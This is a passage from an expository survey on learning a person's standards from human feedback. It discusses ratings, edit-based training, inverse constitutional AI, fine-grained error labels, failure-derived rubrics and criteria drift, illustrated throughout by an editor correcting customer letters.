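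A rating also needs a cut-off. If the editor gives a letter 3 out of 5, she may mean that it is barely good enough or not quite good enough. The annotators also rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, which helps to show what was wrong with an answer. Averaging those ratings would again allow a rule to be traded away, since a 5 on everything else could make up for a 1 on correctness.

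The four kinds of answer give different information about the two drafts at the start of this section, both of which the editor would reject.

| What she is asked | Her answer | Shows that both are errors? | Shows that B is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | A | No | Yes |
| Which is better, or neither? | Neither | Yes | No |
| Is each one acceptable? | No, no | Yes | No |
| How good is each one, from 1 to 5? | 2, 1 | Only with a known cut-off | Yes |

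Asking her which draft is better and then whether she would send it takes one more click than asking only for the ranking. But her answers don't show that she objected to the invented date and price.

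## Learning from edits to a draft

An edit is the most informative correction that people routinely give to text. If an editor strikes out a date in a letter and changes a price, the two versions show where the faults were, how she repaired them and roughly how much effort it took. She would have made the changes anyway, because she needs a letter she can send. Someone who says only that draft A is better than draft B doesn't identify what is wrong with either.

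### Three training signals in one edit

Misra and colleagues study how to fine-tune a language model on records of edits. Each record contains the context, the model's draft and the user's final text.

The simplest method treats the final text as a demonstration and looks for the policy that maximises

average of log P(final text | context)

This works badly when the user fixes only some of the draft's errors. If they delete an invented date but miss an invented price, the model learns to write the price.

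She presumably still prefers the final text to the draft, so the pair can also serve as a comparative judgement. Direct preference optimisation then maximises

average of log σ(λ × (movement of final text − movement of draft))

As before, movement is log(new probability ÷ starting probability).

The amount of editing gives a cost. Misra and colleagues measure it by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The learner first fits a model that predicts this cost from the context and the draft, by minimising

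average of (predicted cost − observed cost)²

It then trains a policy to minimise the predicted cost plus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Because predictions may be too low for unfamiliar drafts, the theoretical version uses the highest cost that any model consistent with the data predicts. This is usually impractical to compute, and Misra and colleagues didn't test it.

### From edits to preferences

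Using an edit as a preference requires an assumption about how people edit. Misra and colleagues define the ideal policy as the one with the best balance between low expected editing cost and staying close to the starting model. They then assume that, for any two texts A and B,

P(user turns A into B) ÷ P(user turns B into A) = ideal probability of B ÷ ideal probability of A

The balance equation means that if the ideal policy writes B four times as often as A, the user is four times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has some minimum chance of turning any draft into the best possible text.

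A pair of letters can enter the data in two ways: the model writes A and the editor changes it to B, or the reverse. The balance equation implies that

P(the change was from A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((cost of B − cost of A) ÷ λ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected editing effort in place of scores, which justifies training on edits as preferences. But it also makes the strength of a preference depend on the amount of typing.

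Suppose letter A gives a price as £15 when it should be £50, and letter B is correct. A needs two character changes and B needs none. If λ is 10, the formula implies that 45% of edits between these letters would replace the right price with the wrong one. If A instead needed 100 characters of restyling, only about one edit in 22,000 would turn B into A. A smaller λ would raise the share of edits that correct the price, but never to 100%.

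The three signals suit different conditions, and imitation works best when users usually correct the draft fully. If the editor has at least a 50% chance of turning any draft into the best letter, her edits at least halve the distance between the model's output distribution and the ideal one. If the chance is 10%, up to 90% of that distance may remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't necessarily remove it.

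The guarantee for preference learning doesn't depend on that chance, but it requires the balance equation to hold and the recorded pairs to cover the kinds of text that new policies might write. The guarantee for learning from cost doesn't require the balance equation. Learning from cost has the advantage when the other two methods do badly, the cost depends on the draft in a simple way, and the starting model already gives good texts a reasonable probability.

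### Choosing a policy by the editing it needs

Misra and colleagues tested two ways to combine signals. Their early ensemble trains one policy on the preference and imitation objectives together. Their late ensemble trains several policies and chooses one for each new request, using the editing costs observed so far. After trying each policy once, it chooses the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α × √(log of the round number ÷ number of times used)

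The second term favours policies that the method has rarely tried. In round 56, with α = 0.1, a policy that has averaged 0.40 over 50 uses scores 0.37. Another that has averaged 0.45 over 5 uses scores 0.36, so the method tries the second policy again because its score is lower.

A language model simulated the users in these experiments, editing summaries and emails to match hidden preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A strong user enforced every preference, and a weak user enforced only a random selection each time. Misra and colleagues trained a smaller model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had a strong user edit its outputs for 200 new requests. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The last column shows how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting.

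| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

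Imitation did much worse on summaries when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference learning did best on emails, but on the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training. Preference learning and the early ensemble both tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions before measuring the edits.

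The late ensemble had the smallest worst gap but was not the best method in any of the four settings. Its advantage over the early ensemble was 0.003, much less than the variation between runs. When a different language model played the user in the tests, the worst gaps were 0.086 and 0.096, a difference that was also within the variation between runs. Combining the signals avoided the worst failures, but these results give little reason to prefer the late ensemble to the early one.

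Choosing the policy whose drafts need the least editing can also favour the wrong one. Suppose one policy gets a price wrong in every letter, and another gets every price right but writes an opening paragraph that the editor always restyles. The late ensemble would learn to use the first policy, because correcting a price takes less editing than restyling a paragraph.

### Two characters or a hundred

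The number of edits doesn't measure how serious an error is. Changing £15 to £50 takes two character edits and stops the company from offering furniture at less than a third of its price. Restyling a paragraph can easily take over a hundred, and may only suit the editor's taste. If edits are counted by word, the price correction counts as one. If that count is then divided by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do, the same mistake counts half as much in a letter twice as long.

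The problem also occurs when doctors edit. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. One AI draft said that surgeons do not put a needle into the eye. A doctor changed only that sentence, to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Across the two editing methods they tested, the researchers counted 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 63 deletions of redundant detail. If a learner weighted edits by length, its model of these doctors' priorities could easily rank brevity above accuracy.

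Edit distance is loosely related to how serious an error is. When the doctors disagreed strongly with a draft, they often deleted all of it and started again. But a large distance can also come from a fussy reader, and a dangerous mistake may need only a small edit. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes measuring the editing load by content and theme. This could help separate changes of fact from changes of tone, but someone would still have to decide how much each matters.

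### Describing the preference in words

Gao and colleagues, who designed the two tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted, left the model's weights alone. Their method, CIPHER, keeps written descriptions of what the user seems to want:

1. For a new request, it finds the most similar past requests and retrieves the preference descriptions stored with them.
2. A language model merges these into one description.
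3. The writing model receives the description with the request and produces a draft.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance exceeds a set tolerance, a language model writes a new description to explain the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used.

When GPT-4 simulated the user, the best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Gao and colleagues also tested two methods that learned a single description for every kind of document. For summaries, both led to more editing than no learning did, because a preference that suits one kind of document can make another worse. An edit is therefore of limited use unless the system can estimate which kinds of document it applies to.

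A written description is useful because the user can read and correct it. If CIPHER wrote "prefers letters without delivery dates", the user could change this to "wants evidence for every claim". But CIPHER uses edit distance to decide whether an edit is large enough to explain. With a tolerance of five tokens, it would treat a corrected price as too small to explain and store its current description as though that description had worked.

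Less editing also doesn't show that the descriptions are right. Gao and colleagues checked how often an inferred description was closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preferences for other kinds. The most accurate of the four versions of CIPHER was right 57% of the time for summaries and 49% for emails, where guessing would give 20% and 25%. It also needed the most editing in both tasks. The amount of editing varied considerably between runs, so this doesn't show that accuracy makes drafts worse, but it is a good reason to measure accuracy and editing separately.

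Gao and colleagues also tested CIPHER with three people, who left 60% of its summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the model had been given the true preference. However, the researchers told the participants which preferences to apply, so the test is weak evidence of whether CIPHER can discover a person's own preferences.

### What real editors leave in

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, doctors who could edit the AI's drafts directly changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks. A learner that treated the final text as his standard would learn one week instead of two.

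The doctors also wrote much shorter answers without a draft, averaging 90 characters from scratch and 335 when they edited a draft. So the edited answers aren't what they would have written themselves, but other doctors rated them as more accurate and complete. The letters an editor writes from scratch and the letters she edits may therefore imply different standards, and neither is obviously the right one.

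Sometimes the reader misses the mistake. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, as the review *For the record* points out.

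If the editor made four changes in the first two paragraphs of a long letter and none in the next six, she may have stopped reading. A cautious learner could give less weight to the text after her last change, although the later paragraphs may just have been better.

Some drafts are never used, so they produce no edits to learn from. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of AI drafts. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so an unused draft may have been bad or just unnecessary.

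### What real editors add

The editor may know things that aren't in the model's context. Suppose she phones the warehouse, learns that the sofa is coming on the 16th, and adds that date to a letter. Her edit follows her rule, since the date has support. But the model's context doesn't include the phone call, so a model trained to imitate the final letter learns to write dates without evidence.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common in practice. It examined 30,000 clinical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited, and estimates that over 45% contained at least one edit that the model's inputs could not support.

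They could not publish these notes, so for their training experiments they had GPT-5.5 edit AI-drafted hospital summaries to match ones that clinicians had written. They fine-tuned three small models on the results. The models' summaries matched the clinicians' better in some respects but contained more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Reversing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this and kept much of the improvement.

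Jeong and colleagues split each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes made with a single intention. A language model then labelled each edit by whether the inputs supported it and whether it was a general improvement or a personal preference. Distinguishing improvements from preferences was difficult. The model agreed with the majority of experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on 16.

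Jeong and colleagues also tried removing personal edits, because they wanted to improve the model for clinicians in general. Someone who wants to learn one editor's standards can't remove them, because a personal edit may reflect either her taste, such as a preference for shorter greetings, or something she counts as an error even though her colleagues don't.

Researchers can collect reasons along with edits by giving editors a list of faults to work from. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers edit 1,057 AI-generated paragraphs using seven categories of fault, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition. This makes the purpose of a change clearer, but an editor whose main objection isn't on the list can't record it.

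The missing information also limits how well a system can anticipate edits. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) tested whether language models could predict the changes that real users would ask for next in conversations with an AI. Some requests were inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained a model to withhold suggestions that were unlikely to be right.

### Reading the rule from the repair

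An edit usually narrows down the property, because the fault is probably in the words that changed. The repair can narrow it further. If the editor replaces "14 March" with "16 March", she doesn't object to dates in general. If she replaces it with "once the warehouse has confirmed a date", she probably objects to the lack of evidence for the date. Deleting the date leaves both explanations open. People also repair the same fault differently. When another doctor in the study by Sharma and colleagues came across the false sentence about needles, he told the system to remove it.

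The text the editor leaves unchanged, such as a confirmed delivery date, gives some evidence about the limit and scope of her rule. If she also leaves in one small unsupported claim, her limit may be above zero, or she may have missed the claim. A single letter doesn't show whether her rule also covers refunds or letters to suppliers.

How serious she considered each error remains the hardest thing to learn from her edits. The final letter looks the same whether she would have held it back over the price, the greeting or neither. Separating her changes into atomic edits would at least let someone ask which ones she would have held the letter back for.

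## Turning judgements into written criteria

If a system wrote down what it took the editor's standard to be, she could read it and object. Working out what to write is harder. Suppose she prefers draft A to draft B, and A is 60 words shorter, leaves out the delivery date, opens with an apology and uses the customer's surname. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain her choice. The attribution problem is that two outputs usually differ in many ways, and the choice between them doesn't show which differences mattered.

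*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that the student wanted a university near the start of the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model, however, treats every difference between the two universities as an equally plausible reason for the choice. The study's text encoder describes each option with 4,096 numbers, but each participant made only 20 choices, so a vast number of weightings would fit any participant's choices perfectly.

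Earlier sections described rewards written as code and preferences inferred from edits, both of which are readable. Written criteria can also come from comparisons, marked errors and failed outputs.

### Principles that reproduce past choices

In constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the list. They look for a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible:

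1. Show a language model a pair of outputs and the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it. Do this for each pair.
2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group at random.
4. For each principle and each pair, ask the model which output the principle favours, or whether it is irrelevant. Compare the answers with the real choices.
5. Discard principles that don't help or rarely apply. Rank the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keep the top few.

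The first step produces plausible guesses, and the fourth tests them. Removing the testing and filtering lowered performance on every dataset the researchers tried.

The fifth step is better suited to summarising general preferences than to finding errors. Suppose the editor has made 100 comparisons. "Choose the shorter letter" applies to 90 of them and matches her choice in 60, so its score is 60 − 30 = 30. "Choose the letter with fewer unsupported claims" applies to only 20 but matches her choice in 19, so its score is 19 − 1 = 18. Her taste for brevity therefore ranks above the rule she actually enforces. By default, the method also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If three letters in a hundred promised a refund that the company didn't owe, the method would drop a principle against such promises, however serious she thought them.

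Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial choices that followed known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions often came close to those principles. They then took human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed them, so that a language model couldn't do well by relying on its own preferences. With a constitution drawn from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the choices in a separate test set, compared with 27% without one. The constitution didn't help on the original choices, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them.

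The test closest to the editor's case used two people with different preferences, who had made 9 and 12 choices. The method generated three principles for each person. Each set improved predictions of that person's choices but didn't transfer well to the other person's. Because there were so few choices, the test used the same data that had produced the principles, so it is weak evidence that a dozen comparisons are enough to learn someone's standards.

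### From a list of principles to a verdict

A constitution doesn't settle what to do when its principles conflict. Suppose the editor's constitution has three principles: prefer fewer unsupported claims, shorter letters and warmer letters. Draft A is short and warm but invents a date. Draft B is longer and cooler, but all its claims are supported. A majority vote of the principles picks A by two to one. A priority vote, which follows whichever applicable principle has the best record, picks B if the principle about claims has been the most accurate, so A's warmth can't make up for its invented date.

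In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this step matters, using three datasets and six sets of models. They also tried refining the principles with a procedure called ICAI+, which drops poor candidates early and rewrites middling ones after showing a language model where they succeeded and failed. The table gives the share of unseen choices that each way of combining principles predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

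| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed only 73% of the time. Refinement raised this to 78%. The language model's small lead in accuracy may not be due to the principles, because a model can fill the gaps in vague principles with its own preferences. Someone who read the principles would then be misled about how the system decides.

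Models also vary in how they interpret the same principle. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which output it favoured only about 73% of the time, and refinement hardly changed this. A single model asked twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time.

Majority voting predicted these choices better than priority voting did. But the datasets record the general preferences of many people, who presumably trade one quality against another, so we can infer little from the result about one editor's rule against unsupported claims. The form of the combining rule can also bias what a learner finds. With 31 principles, a decision tree needs only 63 end points to represent a priority vote exactly, but at least 32,768 to represent a majority vote. A learner limited to small trees will therefore tend to find priorities whether or not the person has them.

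Clifford and colleagues suggest looking more closely at comparisons whose verdict depends on how the criteria are combined. These would make good questions for the editor. If the majority vote picks draft A and the priority vote picks draft B, her answer shows whether she thinks a short, warm letter can make up for an invented date.

### Dimensions that a person can edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues narrow down the possible reasons before anyone makes a choice. Their method takes a collection of options, such as films, and finds a few named dimensions on which people might plausibly choose between them:

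1. Sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. Ask the model which option in a pair is higher on each dimension, and turn its answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.
5. For each dimension, find the combination of the encoder's 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores.

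For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, action intensity and humour. The learner then has to estimate only ten weights for each person.

After each choice, the system can show the person what it has inferred. In one version, the person keeps or removes each inference. In the other, they can change it to any of five levels, which for films run from "skip" to "love". The system averages these answers to get a target for each weight, then chooses the weights that minimise

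loss on the choices + (λ ÷ 2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ ÷ 2) × (distance from the targets)²

The number λ discourages large weights, and μ sets how much the person's edits count.

Suppose the editor chooses a letter that is better than its rival by one unit on evidence and one unit on brevity. With λ = 1 and no edits, the learner splits the credit equally, giving each dimension a weight of 0.34. If she keeps the inference about evidence and removes the one about brevity, the targets might be 1 and 0. With μ = 1, the weights become 0.65 for evidence and 0.15 for brevity. With one click, she has shifted most of the credit to evidence. Brevity still gets some because the formula pulls the weights toward her targets without forcing them to match.

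Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. In each experiment, one third of the people only made choices, and the other two thirds each used a different version of the editing. The researchers predicted each person's choices from that person's other choices. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

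| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, against the same number of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep-or-remove edits, against named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Five-level edits, against named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because random directions are easy to beat. The researchers also tried principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted better than these for dilemmas and about equally well for films. For films, then, the names probably added little accuracy, and their value is that a person can read them.

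The edits helped most after only a few choices, and the advantage shrank as choices accumulated. That suits an editor who doesn't want to compare hundreds of letters. But the weight μ needed tuning, because the live experiment had given people's edits too much influence. The gains in the table use settings that the researchers chose afterwards, always using data from different participants than the ones they tested. A new kind of text would need its own pilot study.

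A larger limitation is that a language model supplied the list. If none of the ten dimensions for customer letters concerned evidence, the editor could remove every wrong inference and still be unable to give her real reason.

### Marking the error and naming its type

It may be simpler to ask her for the reason as she judges. *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (2020) proposed asking people who score a plan to also say which of its features they liked or disliked. For text, a person can mark the wrong words and name the kind of error.

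In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; text that was false or that the source passages didn't support; and missing information. The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge relevance clause by clause, another to judge facts sentence by sentence, and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer.

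During training, the language model received a weighted reward at the end of each clause or sentence. The reward was +0.3 for a relevant clause and −0.3 for an irrelevant one, and +0.5 for a sound sentence and −0.5 for an unsupported one. The model could therefore learn which sentence was at fault, which a single score for the whole answer doesn't show.

This took annotators about six minutes per question, roughly as long as comparing four answers. The resulting model made fewer errors of each type than one trained on comparisons. Annotators judged its answers better overall 30.5% of the time, worse 24.5% of the time and tied otherwise, so overall quality improved modestly.

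Separate types also let a designer change the balance between them. When the researchers doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, but the share of sentences that passed the factual reward model fell from 86% to 76%. The three rewards conflicted, and because they were added together, a gain in one quality could still offset a loss in another. Leaving completeness aside, a letter with a single relevant, supported sentence of one clause would earn 0.8. A letter with two such sentences and a third that was relevant but invented would earn 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. The second letter would therefore score higher, even though the labels had correctly marked the editor's error in it.

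Later work uses the marks to make better comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained on the resulting pairs of texts, each with one deliberate difference. This addresses the attribution problem directly by removing most of the irrelevant differences.

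The full procedure took 455 seconds for two answers, compared with 419 for only choosing between them. In human comparisons, the model trained on stepwise rewrites had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, while the model trained on ordinary choices had 1465. The 95% interval for this difference only just excluded zero. Training on just the first and last versions gave 1612, so most of the gain came from rewriting the answers at all.

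Different annotators seldom marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, so an unmarked sentence may still have a fault. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), pairs of people who marked errors in summaries also agreed little. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their agreement was 0.28 to 0.34 when the marked passages only had to overlap, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error had to match too. Someone learning one editor's standard doesn't need her to agree with her colleagues, but can't use their marks to find what she missed.

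Labels can also record how serious an error is, which none of the other signals in this section does directly. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) prompts a language model to copy out each error in a translation, name its category and rate it minor, major or critical. The editor could do the same, labelling "On 14 March" as a critical unsupported claim and a long-winded greeting as a minor style error. This would give the learner the property and the seriousness in a few seconds, but the learner would still have to work out the limit and the scope.

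### Rubrics built from failures

A rubric can also start from outputs that someone already knows are wrong. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built rubrics for the working that a language model writes out as it solves a problem:

1. Collect worked solutions that reached the wrong answer.
2. Ask a language model to summarise each one, keeping only the steps that affected the answer.
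3. Show a model the summary and the correct answer, and ask what went wrong.
4. Record each error as a short description, a keyword and details of how to recognise it.
5. Merge related keywords.

To judge a new solution, a language model picks the relevant keywords, then checks the solution for the errors listed under them. It rejects the solution if any error applies, whatever the solution's strengths. The rubric also keeps errors that occurred only once. For both reasons, it suits an error criterion better than a ranking of principles by how many choices they explain.

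With the rubrics, which had roughly 250 errors each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 63% of wrong coding solutions, up from 12%, and 61% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 16%. The gain in chemical engineering was small, from 78% to 83%. But the model also rejected more good work. The averages in the paper imply that the share of correct mathematical solutions it accepted fell from about 92% to about 56%. An editor might accept that many false alarms if missing an error were very serious, but she would spend much of her day reading letters with nothing wrong in them.

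Weir and colleagues also used a rubric as the reward for training a small model on mathematics. The model reached 15.2% accuracy, compared with 10.5% when a language model judged without a rubric and 16.1% when a program checked every answer. The paper describes the gain over judging without a rubric as 45%, which is a relative improvement equal to 4.7 percentage points. The rubric needed only 200 solutions that the researchers had checked and found wrong.

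The method brought no overall gain on philosophy and psychology questions, and with a Qwen model in place of Claude it did worse on coding than no rubric. Even among the solutions that had supplied the rubric's errors, Claude recognised only 44% of the wrong coding solutions and 43% of the wrong mathematical ones, so writing an error down evidently doesn't ensure that a model will notice it again.

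For the editor's letters, such a rubric might list "gives a delivery date that isn't in the order record" and "promises that the fabric will never fade". It would catch those mistakes the next time but miss the first invented warranty, because nobody has made that mistake yet. Her own rule would cover all three. Someone has to generalise from a list of failures, which is tedious when the list has 250 items.

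One way to broaden a criterion is to study where a judge using it goes wrong. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from texts that experts had scored. They kept the drafts that produced scores closest to the experts', showed GPT-4 the texts where it disagreed most with the experts, and asked it to revise the criteria. On one set of news summaries, this raised the correlation with expert scores from 0.58 to 0.64. If the editor rejected a letter with an invented warranty that her rubric had passed, the same procedure could broaden "delivery date" to "claim about the order", and perhaps eventually to "claim".

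### Whether a principle that predicts is a reason

With all of these methods, readers may wrongly assume that a principle that fits someone's judgements is the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues warn against this. Their results don't show that the original annotators used the principles, and several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Some of their constitutions for AlpacaEval included a rule to prefer verbose or redundant answers, which the annotators probably didn't have in mind. Length may have swayed them without their noticing, or the longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted.

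The editor's choices could mislead in the same way. Suppose 40 of her comparisons pair a letter that has an unsupported claim with one that doesn't, and in 38 of them the claim is a delivery date. "Prefer letters without dates" explains those 38 choices as well as her real rule does. Only the other two comparisons distinguish the two rules, and because she misses about one unsupported claim in eight, two aren't enough to be sure which rule she follows. The artificial tests with cats and dogs were much easier, because the researchers wrote each set of pairs to illustrate a particular principle.

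Asking the person to approve the principle doesn't fully solve this either. In the film experiment of Wojtowicz and colleagues, people clearly preferred the summaries that took account of their keep-or-remove edits, although those edits hadn't improved predictions at all. They may have recognised something true about their tastes that 20 choices were too few to reveal. They may also have liked a flattering description, or one they had helped to write. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so I would treat approval as a reason to test a principle further, not as confirmation of it. A useful next step is to change only the property the principle names, for example by showing the editor the same letter with and without a confirmed date.

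Even so, a written criterion has large practical advantages. The editor can correct it, as she could correct one of CIPHER's descriptions, and revise it when her standards change. The company can give it to a different model. Findeis and colleagues found that a constitution from GPT-4o still worked with Claude models, though less well. The disagreements that Clifford and colleagues measured suggest that anyone who moves a list of criteria to another model should check the verdicts again.

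The main objection is that people can't put everything they care about into words. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) notes that many studies deal with preferences that are hard to express as a measurable property, so researchers have to learn them from people's responses. In one of its examples, doctors in a study preferred longer decision trees, although designers often assume that shorter ones are easier to understand. "Warm" is probably hard for the editor to define in the same way. She can recognise a warm letter, but a written definition might produce forty letters with the same line about hoping the customer is having a lovely week. Findeis and colleagues accept that a reward model nobody can read may be the better choice when accuracy matters most.

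I don't think the editor has to choose one approach for everything. A written rule could reject letters with unsupported claims, such as an invented date, however warm they are, and a reward model trained on her comparisons could rank the rest. The rule would still need examples. Unless she decides whether "Your sofa should be with you soon" counts as a claim, the answer will depend on the language model applying her rule.

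## When the person's standards shift or their judgements mislead

Suppose the editor decides that "Your sofa should be with you soon" makes no claim that needs support, and lets it through. A month later, a customer complains that "soon" meant seven weeks, and the editor starts striking the phrase. If a learner pools all her corrections, her strike rate for the phrase will be about half. Under a noisily rational model of choice, this looks like indifference or carelessness, although she consistently applied one standard before the complaint and another after it.

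The methods described so far mostly assume that a person has one fixed standard and that their judgements reflect it, with some noise. But the standard can change, and a judgement can reflect no standard or rest on a mistake the person can't see.

### Criteria that form during grading

*Criteria drift* is the name that *Who Validates the Validators?* gives to changes in people's criteria as they grade. The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs:

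1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. A language model writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is a short program or an instruction to another language model, and it passes or fails an output.
3. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best agrees with those marks.

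Agreement depends on how many bad outputs a check catches and how many good ones it wrongly fails. In a test on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen used 16 marked outputs to choose four checks, which together caught 73% of the bad descriptions. An earlier tool that chose its own criteria used nine checks and caught 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a set of medical transcripts, both caught only a third of the bad outputs.

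The researchers then watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most items.

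Another participant hadn't considered whether the model could pick out "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike if it dropped the symbol, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." In the terms used for the editor, a new criterion adds a property, changing "every" to "most" relaxes a limit, and the hashtag question is about scope.

The marks didn't always reflect these changes. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, just to be consistent with earlier marks. A learner would take those marks as evidence that the old standard still applied.

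The paper argues that the participants' criteria might not have settled even after another hour or two, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, and new outputs could prompt further changes. It compares the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes. But the sessions were too short to show whether the criteria would eventually settle.

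### A new standard or a reaction to the drafts

Participants who relaxed "every" to "most" may have realised their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit a mediocre model. The editor's standard could shift for either reason. After thirty drafts full of invented dates, she may consider one vague promise harmless, either because it is harmless or because the invented dates were worse.

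In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant worked through three requests to a language model, such as one for weight-loss advice. They wrote criteria after reading each request, then read three answers and revised or added to their criteria.

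The experts wrote some of the new criteria in response to mistakes. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Other criteria described something the answers already did. After an answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Neither group wrote any criteria about visual formatting before seeing the answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8.

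Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to the outputs shown. They compare the second possibility to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on anything else. Their study can't separate the two, because everyone saw the same three answers to each request. Showing different answers to different groups would help. If the only people who asked for an opening verdict were those who had seen one, the criterion probably came from the answer. Those people might still be right to want it, since people often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have thought of.

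The two studies support different advice. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, so that the outputs don't influence them, and review outputs afterwards if there is time. But in the EvalGen study, one participant who had chosen criteria first thought everyone should have to see at least 20 outputs before choosing. A sensible compromise for the editor is to write one list before she sees any drafts and another after she has read some, and to keep both. If "open with an apology" appears only on the second list, someone can ask her about it again after she has read letters that open differently.

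### Rating the same idea twice

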